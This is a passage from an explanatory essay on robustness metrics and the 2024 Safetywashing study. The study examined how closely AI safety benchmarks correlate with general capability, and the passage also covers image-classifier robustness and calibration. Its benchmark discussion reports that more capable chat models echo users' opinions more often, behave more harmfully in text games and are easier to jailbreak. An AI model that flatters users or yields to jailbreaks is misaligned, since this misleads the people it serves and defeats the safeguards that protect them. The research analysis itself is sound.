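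The size of the gains fits this explanation. ImageNet's labellers had instructions to collect photographs and leave out paintings and drawings. YFCC comes from a photo-sharing site, while LAION comes from the web at large. The two training sets were the same size and gave almost the same advantage on ImageNet-V2, which contains ordinary photographs, but LAION's advantage was three to five times as large on renditions and sketches. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier found that pretraining on ten times more ImageNet-style data barely helped with renditions, whereas Instagram pictures, which include renditions, could help.

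This is exposure to the same kind of picture, which doesn't require copies of the test pictures. Shi and colleagues note that CLIP's developers thought direct overlap unlikely, but Shi and colleagues also say it is unclear whether these test sets still differ from the training data when models are trained on so much of the web. A direct test would be to remove everything resembling the test pictures from the training set and retrain the model, but neither Shi and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues did this.

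More recent evidence comes from tasks whose pictures are rarer online. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 methods, including zero-shot classification with CLIP, GPT-4o and other models available by 2024. The zero-shot models averaged 82% on simple test sets of shapes, toys, faces and clothes, but 32% on wildlife-camera photographs, satellite images and tissue slides. CLIP did no better than chance on the slides. Part of the gap comes from the difficulty of the tasks and from the wording of the questions, which could change a score by up to 37 points. The zero-shot models' lack of training on these tasks may also have contributed, though CLIP did well on sketches without being trained on ImageNet's labels.

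Contact cannot explain every gain from data. In the same experiments, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet instead of an untrained one raised average accuracy on the wildlife, satellite and tissue sets from 51% to 67%, across four architectures. ImageNet has almost no satellite images or tissue slides, so these networks must have learned features that are useful for unfamiliar pictures. But Jeon and colleagues didn't subtract what standard accuracy would predict, so this gain may reflect greater capability.

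Most of the above-trend gain from web-scale data on renditions and sketches is therefore best explained by training on images like those in the tests. The smaller gain on ImageNet-V2 is best explained by a mismatch between the standard test and the training data. The remaining gains, such as the 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, could be robustness in a stricter sense, but they are small and uneven. Augmentation produces the clearest gains that standard accuracy does not explain, on corrupted images and on shifts that resemble corruption.

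A car maker who wants a classifier to work in fog should train it on fog. But the resulting score is then weak evidence of how the classifier will handle conditions that nobody foresaw, which is why Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers to declare any training on ImageNet-C's corruptions. It is hard for a developer who trains on billions of web pictures to know what to declare, because many of the pictures are already blurred, dark or heavily compressed.

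## How the 2024 Safetywashing study tested safety benchmarks against capability

For image classifiers, researchers measure capability by accuracy on ImageNet's own test set, and a trend line shows how much of a robustness score that accuracy predicts. Language models have no single equivalent test. Safety researchers also want more than correct labels from language models, which should, for example, answer truthfully, treat different groups fairly and refuse dangerous requests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined twelve capability benchmarks into one score per model, compared it with a wide range of safety benchmarks, and found that around half of them correlated closely with it.

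The team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and several universities. Dan Hendrycks, who co-created ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A, proposed the study.

### Where the word comes from

The 2024 study's title uses a word that Scholl (2022) had proposed in *Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, by analogy with greenwashing, which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. Scholl's example was the oil company Chevron, which spends little on a two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl expected more people to present their projects as safer than they were as AI alignment attracted more money and attention. One company was already training models to operate every kind of software and calling this the "safest path to general intelligence". The word may be older, since a commenter recalled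 often hearing "safety-washing" among people working on AI ethics in 2018.

Scholl noted that greenwashing often does a little good, and that some of the people who do it sincerely care. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels, for example, probably save some water. Ren and colleagues likewise leave motives out of their definition of safetywashing. They use the term for counting a technique as safety research when it does not improve safety disproportionately to a model's other properties. They call a disproportionate improvement *differential safety progress*.

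Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) had already explained the reasoning behind this standard in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. Suppose models B and C both score higher than model A on a safety metric, but only C is also more capable in general. Greater capability can prevent accidents, but it also lets a model do more damage when someone misuses it or loses control of it, so C's effect on overall risk is unclear despite its higher safety score. Hendrycks and Mazeika called C's extra capability a *capabilities externality* and asked safety researchers to measure it alongside the safety metric.

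They also predicted where such externalities would appear. Training a model on users' preferences would make it more capable, because users prefer smarter models. Improving its truthfulness would also make it more capable, because truthfulness depends partly on accuracy. However, they only measured anomaly detection in image classifiers. Ren and colleagues set out to measure the connection between safety and capability across the field.

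### Twelve benchmarks, one capabilities score

The calculation starts from a table $B$ with one row for each of $m$ models and one column for each of $b$ capability benchmarks. The twelve benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU), school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), medicine (MedQA), science questions (ARC Challenge), logic (LogiQA), common sense (HellaSwag, PIQA, Winogrande and COPA), predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), and a mix of hard reasoning tasks (BBH). Scores vary much more on some benchmarks than on others, so Ren and colleagues rescale each column to mean 0 and variance 1. A rescaled score of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average model on any benchmark.

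*Principal component analysis* reduces the twelve columns to one. Each model is a point in a space with twelve axes. If the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities, the points would form a round cloud. But models that are good at medicine also tend to be good at logic and mathematics, so the cloud is long and thin, and the first principal component is the direction of its long axis. In symbols, it is the list of weights $w$, with total length 1, that spreads the models out the most:

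$$\mathrm{PC}_1=\underset{\|w\|=1}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{Var}(Bw),\qquad \text{capabilities score}_i=(B\cdot\mathrm{PC}_1)_i.$$

A model's *capabilities score* is its position along this axis, a weighted sum of its twelve rescaled results. When the benchmarks are all closely related, the weights are nearly equal and the score is close to a plain average. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, ran the same analysis on five benchmarks and got weights between 0.44 and 0.46.

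The share of the variance that lies along the long axis shows how much a single number can summarise. For $b$ benchmarks that all have the same correlation $r$ with one another, it is

$$\frac{1+(b-1)\,r}{b}.$$

If the twelve capability benchmarks were unrelated, the capabilities score would capture 8.3% of the variation in their results. Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of 67.5% between the benchmarks. If every pair had that correlation, the score would capture 70.2% of the variation. They report 70.8%, so the average correlation and the share captured give nearly the same information. The score does not capture the remaining 29% or so.

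The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in people in 1904. Those who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, and he attributed this to a single factor, *g*, or general intelligence. According to Krakauer, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in human test scores. Researchers still disagree about whether *g* is a real ability or only a statistical summary, and the same doubt applies to language models. Their scores on different benchmarks may be correlated because the models all learn from much the same text, or because each new release improves on the last in every respect.

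Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the two possibilities as a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them. Benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds. Ren and colleagues call capability an "upstream" factor, which suggests that it causes the safety scores, but their method shows only that the two are correlated.

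### The models and the correlations

Ren and colleagues tested 27 *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 *chat models*, most of them versions of the same base models trained further to follow instructions. All were open models available by the first half of 2024, came from families such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Falcon and Gemma, and had between half a billion and 180 billion parameters. The researchers analyzed the two groups separately, and the first component captured 78.3% of the variance among base models and 70.8% among chat models.

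Among the chat models, Mixtral 8x22B had the highest capabilities score (4.85) and the smallest Qwen the lowest (−7.56). Llama-3 8B scored 1.10, almost level with Llama-2 70B at 1.21, although it has about a ninth as many parameters. Zero is the average of the model pool, so the scores only compare models within that pool. The main analysis leaves out closed models, partly because some benchmarks need the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. When the team recalculated the scores on ten of the benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-4o included, GPT-4o scored clearly higher than every open model.

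Ren and colleagues tested the same models on each safety benchmark and reversed the scale where necessary, so that a higher score always means a safer model. For jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, the score is the share of attempts that fail. For dangerous knowledge, the score falls as the model answers more questions correctly. The *capabilities correlation* is the Spearman correlation between these safety scores and the models' capabilities scores. The paper gives it as a percentage, so 80% means a correlation of 0.80.

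For example, if a safety benchmark ranks five models in order of capability, except that the top two are swapped and the bottom two are swapped, the correlation is 80%. If the second most capable model comes last and the other four keep their order, the correlation is 40%.

A second correlation replaces the capabilities score with the amount of computation used in training. Where developers had not published this, Ren and colleagues estimated it as

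$$\text{operations}\approx 6\times\text{parameters}\times\text{training tokens},$$

a token being a word or a piece of one. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would need about $8.4\times10^{22}$ operations. Estimates were possible for 21 of the 26 chat models, and because a rank correlation uses only the order of the models, rough estimates are good enough. The compute correlation does not depend on which twelve benchmarks the team chose. It is not a fully separate check, however, because compute and the capabilities score put the base models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 96.5%.

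### What counts as high

Ren and colleagues give two comparisons for judging how strong a correlation is. Scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same skills, have a correlation of 81.5%. Pairs of capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5%, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. By these comparisons, a safety benchmark that correlates about this strongly with capability is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. They treat correlations below 40% as low.

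The 67.5% is a slightly lenient standard because it compares one benchmark with another, while the capabilities correlation compares a benchmark with a summary of twelve, in which the quirks of individual tests partly cancel out. The capability benchmarks' own correlations with the capabilities score average 83% for chat models, ranging from 61.5% for MATH to 89.7% for MedQA. These figures are slightly inflated because each benchmark contributes to the score. A safety benchmark at 80% therefore correlates with capabilities about as strongly as a typical capability benchmark does, and one at 62% about as strongly as MATH.

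Ren and colleagues also consider the slope, meaning how much the safety score rises as capability rises. Rank correlation doesn't measure this. If scores rose only from 60.0% to 60.5% across the whole model pool, with more capable models always scoring higher, the correlation would be 100%, but the gain would be too small to advertise as a breakthrough. The benchmarks most open to safetywashing have both a high correlation and a steep slope.

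A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues take their bias results as evidence that something other than capability affects the scores, but not as evidence that the tests measure bias well.

### Results for language models

The table gives the main results in percent. The last column repeats the capabilities correlation for base models.

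| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capability, chat | Compute, chat | Capability, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages | 88.8 | 91.6 | 90.5 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2 | 81.6 | 70.3 |
| ANLI | Correct on sentences that fooled older models | 81.5 | 86.1 | 74.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Chooses the truth over a common misconception | 81.2 | 83.1 | 69.7 |
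| MT-Bench | A judge model rates its answers highly | 78.7 | 79.8 | 64.2 |
| GPQA | Correct on graduate-level science questions | 77.7 | 77.2 | 80.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer its answers | 62.1 | 61.5 | – |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2 | 34.2 | 14.1 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5 | 2.8 | −31.6 |
| GCG jailbreaks | Resists machine-generated strings of characters | −28.4 | −9.2 | −61.5 |
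| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote | −31.4 | −15.2 | −79.2 |
| TAP jailbreaks | Resists prompts that another model refined | −42.8 | −22.5 | −78.7 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | −49.9 | −31.6 | −48.3 |
| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's opinion | −66.8 | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| WMDP | Knows less about weapons and cyberattacks | −81.1 to −87.5 | −83.0 to −91.1 | −88.4 to −92.5 |

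The main results cover 18 language benchmarks, counting WMDP once and excluding calibration, which the team compared with plain accuracy instead. Eight have capabilities correlations above 60%, nine are below 40%, and one is in between, which fits the summary of "around half". Ren and colleagues write in the abstract of the version published at the NeurIPS conference that the capabilities component largely explains the variance in many safety scores. As a rough check, squaring the correlations shows that capability accounts for about 62% of the variation in models' ranks on MT-Bench and 66% on TruthfulQA, but only 39% on Chatbot Arena.

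The results for human preferences match what Hendrycks and Mazeika predicted. In MT-Bench, a language model rates replies in 80 conversations. In Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Developers have used scores on both as evidence of alignment. But some of the best base models, which had no training on human preferences, outscored many chat models on MT-Bench. Since a model can score well without alignment training, a high score is weak evidence that such training worked.

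TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Its 81.2% correlation with capability comes from a multiple-choice version. When chat models wrote their own answers, the share of true answers correlated only 32.8% with capability. A model can raise that share by saying "I have no comment", so Ren and colleagues also calculated a score that requires answers to be both true and informative, which correlated 72.9% with capability. The same questions can therefore fall on either side of the 40% threshold, depending on how the answers are scored.

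The study includes GPQA and QuALITY because researchers use them to work on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions would be expected to follow capability, and in Epoch AI's analysis of newer models, a version of GPQA has the largest weight of any benchmark in the general capability component. But GPQA was introduced as material for experiments in which people try to get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do, and a model's raw score doesn't measure how well that works. The correlation with capability is a fair objection to reporting a higher GPQA score as progress on oversight, but it is little evidence against oversight methods tested with GPQA's questions.

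Among the ethics benchmarks, more capable models do better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise what is morally relevant in a situation. But they tended to do worse on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, which measure behaviour. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge are more likely to measure capability than tests of moral behaviour, though they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring.

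People can easily report the wrong score from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. Some of its questions are ambiguous, and the unbiased response is to say that the text does not give the answer. The others supply the missing information, so they only test reading comprehension, and the benchmark's makers included them for comparison. For chat models, the capabilities correlation is −37.3% on the ambiguous questions and 76.8% on the others. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless presented scores on the unambiguous questions as a safety result for its Gemma models.

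### Jailbreaks and dangerous knowledge

The jailbreak correlation of −42.8% for chat models means that more capable ones tended to be somewhat easier to jailbreak. Ren and colleagues describe the jailbreak correlations as low because they are below 40%, but a negative correlation of this size is as strong as a positive one. The tendency is much stronger among base models, probably because they have little or no training to refuse, so models that write better also produce better harmful text. Refusal training weakens the link, and differences in how developers trained their models matter more.

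WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. More correct answers mean a worse score, and the scores correlate with general capability about as strongly as those of capability benchmarks, but negatively. If a model hasn't had dangerous knowledge removed, its WMDP score therefore adds little information to its capabilities score. The benchmark is useful for testing methods that remove this knowledge, since it shows whether they move the score away from the one expected from the model's capability. Nobody can use WMDP for safetywashing simply by training a bigger model, because the bigger model would get a worse score.

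Some of the team had helped make benchmarks that they tested, including ETHICS, MACHIAVELLI and WMDP. They concluded that ETHICS measures capability and that the other two are distinct from it in the direction they favour. Other researchers can check the numbers by running the benchmarks, but interpreting them takes more judgement. The team counted a correlation of +88% against QuALITY and one of −88% in favour of WMDP.

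### Why AdvGLUE adds little to GLUE

GLUE is a collection of language tests, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. AdvGLUE makes GLUE questions harder with typos, replaced words, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences, chosen to fool BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019. For chat models, AdvGLUE has a capabilities correlation of 65.5%, slightly higher than the 61.7% for the GLUE tasks. If resistance to such tampering were separate from capability, AdvGLUE should have had the lower correlation.

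One reason may be that the attacks were old. Models from 2024 had been trained on far more misspelt and badly phrased text than BERT had, and were not particularly vulnerable to alterations aimed at BERT. AdvGLUE++, whose attacks target chat models from 2023, has a lower correlation of 45.8%. However, the results for individual tasks are erratic. For the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation is 39.3% for AdvGLUE and 74.2% for AdvGLUE++.

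The comparison also doesn't show how closely GLUE and AdvGLUE scores correlate with each other. Given their correlations with capability of 61.7% and 65.5%, the correlation between the two could be anything from about −19% to nearly 100%. A more direct test would measure each model's effective robustness, with GLUE as the standard test and AdvGLUE as the shifted one.

Tests of instruction-following suggest that more capable models are better at following easy instructions but have little advantage when someone works against them. IFEval checks simple requirements, such as a word count, and has a capabilities correlation of 57.8% among chat models. RuLES gives a model rules to follow in 14 scenarios. Its correlation is 41.6% when the test is straightforward, 23.5% when unrelated requests might distract the model, and 16.1% when the user actively tries to make it break a rule. The study's image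 tests, which included ImageNet-A and gradient-based attacks, showed a similar divide.

### Problems that scale will not solve

For most of the areas they cover, Ren and colleagues list the arguments for and against working on the area, then compare them with the measurements. The arguments for adversarial robustness, for example, apply equally to ANLI and to jailbreaks, but ANLI has an 81.5% correlation with capability, while the jailbreak benchmarks have negative correlations. They conclude that verbal reasoning is a poor guide to which benchmarks measure capability. Their results support verbal reasoning more than this conclusion suggests, since Hendrycks and Mazeika had used it two years earlier to correctly predict the results for preferences and truthfulness. It seems to have worked for broad areas and failed for particular benchmarks within them.

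The 2024 Safetywashing study attributes safetywashing to three kinds of incentive. Work by safety teams or well-known safety researchers automatically counts as safety research, even when the same paper by other authors would count as ordinary capability research. Companies under pressure from the public or regulators can point to rising safety scores as a sign of responsibility. Researchers who need money can describe capability work in terms that appeal to funders interested in safety. The study doesn't measure how often any of these happens, but its data show that a developer can raise many safety scores just by training a larger model.

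*Safetywashing* adapts its argument about what safety researchers should do instead from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay about AI research in general. Sutton observed that researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, only for simpler methods with more computation to overtake them. In chess, programs based on massive search beat programs based on an understanding of the game, and similar things happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton's explanation was that researchers planned as if the available computation would stay the same, when it was growing exponentially.

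Ren and colleagues think that safety researchers can make the same mistake by working on the flaws of current models. If a safety property rises with capability, larger models will probably improve it anyway, so researchers would do better to work on problems that persist or get worse with scale. They would also judge a new technique partly by whether it makes safety improve with scale. If a widely used training method made resistance to attack rise with capability, researchers could move on to other problems. A high correlation with capability can therefore be good news for safety, even though it makes the benchmark a poor measure of differential progress.

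The argument depends on the property improving far enough and soon enough. A correlation shows that more capable models do better than less capable ones, but not that any of them is good enough to trust. Anyone who deploys a model today also has to deal with flaws that a later model may not have. The case for leaving such problems alone is strongest where developers already have commercial reasons to fix them. Hendrycks and Mazeika made a related point to researchers who think they must advance capabilities to study safety. They replied that the rest of the field is already advancing capabilities, while many safety problems get little attention.

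Greater capability raises TruthfulQA scores but also increases knowledge of weapons, so larger models aren't necessarily safer overall. Average safety scores could go up while the risk of catastrophic misuse increases.

Ren and colleagues make three main recommendations. Anyone who introduces a safety benchmark should publish its capabilities correlation. Designers should look for safety properties that can be measured separately from capability. Developers should not claim that a model is safer unless its safety has improved out of proportion to its capability, and should not support such claims with benchmarks that correlate highly with capability. They prefer benchmarks designed to exclude capability over rules for using benchmarks that don't, because the BBQ case suggests that developers ignore such rules.

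They also want researchers to recalculate the correlations as training methods change, and there is some evidence that the measure of capability is itself changing. Krakauer found that on four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. Those figures rest on only eight and four models, respectively. In a much larger collection of benchmarks from 2023 onwards, Epoch AI found that the first component captured about half the variance. Anthropic's Claude models scored high on a weak second component because they were good at acting as agents and relatively poor at vision and mathematics. The benchmarks still largely agree, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 in another Epoch AI analysis. The study's correlations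 describe the open models of 2024, and a newer set of models could move individual benchmarks across the 40% threshold in either direction.

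## What the study found for image robustness, and which metrics remove accuracy

Ren and colleagues also tested image classifiers. Accuracy on ImageNet-A had a capabilities correlation of 97.9%, higher than any language benchmark in the study, while accuracy under a gradient-based attack had a correlation of −41.8%. They concluded that accuracy on ImageNet-A may once have measured something distinct but is now largely indistinguishable from overall performance, and that resistance to attack is a separate property. They published no correlation for ImageNet-C.

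### The ImageNet-A result

The capabilities score combines twelve benchmarks for language models, but for image classifiers it is only ImageNet accuracy. The 97.9% is therefore a rank correlation between standard and shifted accuracy, and it summarizes the same trend that Taori and colleagues plotted for ImageNet-A four years earlier. Because it uses only ranks, it does not reflect the bend in that trend.

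The new result extends the trend to newer models. The appendix lists 63 models, including 21 ConvNeXts and ten ResNet-50s with altered training, such as AugMix. Sixteen of the 63 were also trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes.

CLIP models are the best-known exception to the trend, and only one of the 63 models is a CLIP model. One exception hardly changes a rank correlation across 63 models. If 62 of them were in the same order on both tests and one was 29 places out of order, the correlation would still be 97.9%. It would also be about 98% if the 17 weakest models were in random order on ImageNet-A and the other 46 were in the same order on both tests. A pool with twenty CLIP models could have given a much lower correlation.

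ImageNet accuracy is also a narrow measure of capability. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and compared it with an EfficientNet that was then the best ImageNet model. For each of 27 datasets, they trained a simple classifier on each network's features. CLIP did better on 21 of them, including datasets of traffic signs and actions in videos, but the EfficientNet did better on ImageNet. A capabilities score built from many image benchmarks would probably rank CLIP higher than ImageNet accuracy does, and CLIP's ImageNet-A score would then look less exceptional.

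### Why resistance to attack had a negative correlation

The attack was projected gradient descent, or PGD, which changes a picture in small steps. At each step it moves every pixel in the direction that raises the network's loss $L$:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ limits each pixel's total change from its original value to at most $\varepsilon$. Ren and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 8/255, or eight brightness levels. PGD computes new pictures for every model, whereas ImageNet-A uses the same photographs each time. Ren and colleagues suggest that this difference makes fixed tests more open to safetywashing.

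The PGD results come from a different model pool than the ImageNet-A results. The appendix lists 64 models, although the body of the paper says 63. Of these, 52 use one of four designs: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two wider versions of ResNet-50. Within each design, the models differ almost only in the type and strength of their adversarial training. Each of the other 12 models has its own design, which appears at only one training strength. Only one of the 64, a ResNet-50, had ordinary training, and it is the only model in both pools.

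Adversarial training lowers standard accuracy, and stronger training lowers it further. Most of the networks in the pool come from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020). The ordinary ResNet-50 from that paper has a standard accuracy of 75.8%. Training against changes of up to 0.5/255 per pixel reduces this to 73.7%, and training against changes of up to 8/255 reduces it to 54.5%.

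*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared some of the same networks photograph by photograph. A ResNet-50 trained at 4/255 correctly classified 1,812 ImageNet validation photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 got wrong, but it misclassified 7,948 that the ordinary one got right. Its accuracy was 63.9%, compared with 76.15% for the ordinary network.

Adversarial training lowers a network's standard accuracy but makes it more resistant to attack. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019), one adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a standard accuracy of 59.05% and classified roughly 27% of images correctly under a PGD attack of 5/255. An ordinary network would get almost none right.

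A negative correlation is expected in a pool made up mostly of such networks. The table uses six of Salman and colleagues' networks and is based on the assumption that resistance depends first on training strength and then on network size.

| Network | Training strength (/255) | Standard accuracy (%) | Rank by standard accuracy | Assumed rank under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 73.7 | 1 | 5 |
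| ResNet-50 | 2 | 69.1 | 2 | 3 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.5 | 66.1 | 3 | 6 |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 59.6 | 4 | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 54.5 | 5 | 1 |
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 42.1 | 6 | 2 |

At every training strength, ResNet-50 beats ResNet-18 on both tests, so the correlation at a fixed strength is 100%. Across all six networks, it is −66%. Adding designs at one strength would raise the correlation, while adding strengths of one design would lower it. The −41.8% therefore depends heavily on which networks were available.

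A pool of ordinary classifiers would probably not give a meaningful figure, because nearly every score would be close to zero and the ranks would depend on tiny differences. Part of the actual pool already has this problem. Many of its networks were trained against changes limited by their total length (the square root of the summed squares over all pixels) instead of by the change to each pixel. For 17 of the 64 networks, that limit was 0.1 or less, counting the ordinary ResNet-50 as zero. An attack that moves every value in a 224-by-224 colour picture by 8/255 has a length of about 12, so these 17 networks had almost no relevant training.

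Standard accuracy does not automatically bring resistance to attack, and developers can gain resistance by giving up some accuracy. This is good evidence that the two are separate properties, but it doesn't show that classifiers become easier to attack as they become more capable. Ren and colleagues list the argument that scale will solve the problem because a superintelligent system would not be fooled by tiny changes to pixels. A pool dominated by four ResNet designs cannot test this. The contrast between 97.9% and −41.8% reflects differences in the models as well as the tests. Running both tests on both pools would separate the two causes.

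### Did later research abandon accuracy controls?

Ren and colleagues write that early corruption research offered a metric that controlled for capability, but that follow-up work drifted towards evaluations that correlate more highly with capability, which enabled safetywashing. The early work is Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C paper, which introduced relative mCE, a measure of how many points a network loses compared with AlexNet. Ren and colleagues' only example of the follow-up work is the CLIP paper.

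CLIP is a poor example because Radford and colleagues reported effective robustness on seven natural shifts, including ImageNet-A, although they left out ImageNet-C and relative mCE. They found that CLIP models shrank the gap between standard and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. They also compared their best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 of equal ImageNet accuracy, so standard accuracy cannot explain the difference in robustness between those two models.

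They also fitted a new final layer to ImageNet's training photographs, which raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the seven shifts. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A and by 4.7 on renditions, and rose clearly only on ImageNet-V2. The drop on ImageNet-A differs from the pattern across the 63 models in Ren and colleagues' pool, where higher ImageNet accuracy almost always goes with higher ImageNet-A accuracy.

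OpenAI did not advertise the result as a safety advance either. Its announcement, *CLIP*, presented the smaller gap as a sign that CLIP's benchmark scores were more representative of its performance in practice, and called zero-shot testing a better measure of a model's capability.

The complaint is fairer when applied to the field as a whole. Taori and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers typically argued for a robustness method by showing higher accuracy on a robustness test, and that higher standard accuracy often explained the gain. ImageNet-A's main score is plain accuracy. Two of Ren's co-authors, Hendrycks and Basart, helped create the dataset in the same year that relative mCE appeared.

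Relative mCE may also be less independent of accuracy than the complaint implies. Hendrycks and Dietterich published mCE and relative mCE for the seven networks from AlexNet to ResNet-50, plus two DenseNets and two ResNeXts. Across all eleven, clean error has a rank correlation of 0.97 with mCE, which is the nearest available substitute for the ImageNet-C correlation that Ren and colleagues did not calculate. The rank correlation between clean error and relative mCE is −0.11 for the original seven but 0.69 for all eleven. Either the four newer networks are more robust, or relative mCE gives them better scores because they are more accurate. We can distinguish these explanations by examining how relative mCE treats accuracy, but not from the correlation alone.

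### The Brier score and calibration error

RMS calibration error is the study's clearest example of a metric that removes accuracy. It groups a model's predictions by confidence and measures how far each group's accuracy is from that confidence. Ren and colleagues also measured calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a model's predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. After reversing both metrics so that higher means better, they found that across image classifiers, RMS calibration error had a 15.2% correlation with ImageNet accuracy, while the Brier score had a 98.5% correlation.

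Splitting the Brier score into two parts explains the difference. Consider only the model's top answer. Let $C$ be its confidence in that answer, let $Z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p(c)$ be the share of right answers among those given with confidence $c$. For those answers, the error can be written as

$$c-Z=\big(c-p(c)\big)+\big(p(c)-Z\big).$$

Squaring this and taking the average removes the cross term, because $Z$ averages $p(c)$. The average of $(p(c)-Z)^2$ is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, $p(c)(1-p(c))$. Averaging over all levels of confidence gives

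$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C-Z)^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(C-p(C))^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p(C)(1-p(C))\big]}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

RMS calibration error is the square root of the calibration term. The refinement term is usually much larger, and it shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose one model is right 76% of the time and always reports 76% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always reports 99%.

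| Model | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% accurate, 76% confident | 0 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0 points |
| 90% accurate, 99% confident | 0.008 | 0.090 | 0.098 | 9 points |

The overconfident model has a much better (lower) Brier score, but only because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy hardly changes, but call it highly misleading for comparing different models. Their Brier score averages over every class instead of using only the top answer, so this split explains their result but doesn't match it exactly.

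The correlation between RMS calibration error and accuracy varies by benchmark. For chat models, it was 20.1% on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU but 47.9% on PIQA, a test of common sense, which is above the study's 40% cutoff for a low correlation. It is unclear how many image models the study used, since the body of the paper gives 44 and the appendix lists 27.

Dropping the refinement term also discards something useful. If $a$ is a model's overall accuracy, the refinement term equals

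$$a(1-a)-\mathrm{Var}\big(p(C)\big).$$

The variance is large when high-confidence answers are nearly always right and low-confidence answers are doubtful. A model that always reports 76% confidence is perfectly calibrated but does not show which answers a person should check. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called for models that detect when they are performing badly, and a low RMS calibration error is not enough for that.

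### Why subtraction leaves some accuracy in

Subtracting shifted accuracy from standard accuracy doesn't remove accuracy from a robustness score, because the difference shrinks along a probit line as standard accuracy rises. The table extends the earlier example of a line with slope 1 and intercept −0.5.

| Standard accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy on the line (%) | Points lost | Share of accuracy kept (%) | Effective robustness |
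|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40.3 | 19.7 | 67 | 0 |
| 70 | 51.0 | 19.0 | 73 | 0 |
| 80 | 63.4 | 16.6 | 79 | 0 |
| 90 | 78.3 | 11.7 | 87 | 0 |
| 95 | 87.4 | 7.6 | 92 | 0 |

As standard accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, the accuracy drop shrinks from 19 points to about 12, even though the models stay on the same line. Measuring robustness by subtraction would therefore show an improvement of more than a third. Ratios have the same problem. A rule that called a model robust if it kept 90% of its standard accuracy would pass every model on this line above about 93% standard accuracy. Only effective robustness stays the same along the whole line.

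Relative mCE depends on subtraction, so it has the same weakness, but the direction of the bias varies with the severity of the corruption. One can check this roughly using the average error that Hendrycks and Dietterich published for AlexNet on each of the 15 corruptions. For each corruption, one can draw a probit line with slope 1 through AlexNet's result and calculate how many points of accuracy a more accurate network on that line would lose.

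Gaussian noise lowers AlexNet's accuracy by 45.1 points. A network with ResNet-50's standard accuracy on the same line would lose 50.6 points, so its relative corruption error would be 112. Changing the brightness lowers AlexNet's accuracy by only 13.0 points. The same network would lose 11.2 points, for a relative corruption error of 86. Averaging these errors over all 15 corruptions gives the relative mCE that a network would have if it differed from AlexNet only in its position along the lines.

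| Network | Standard accuracy (%) | Relative mCE on AlexNet's lines | Actual relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 103 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.0 | 101 | 80.1 |
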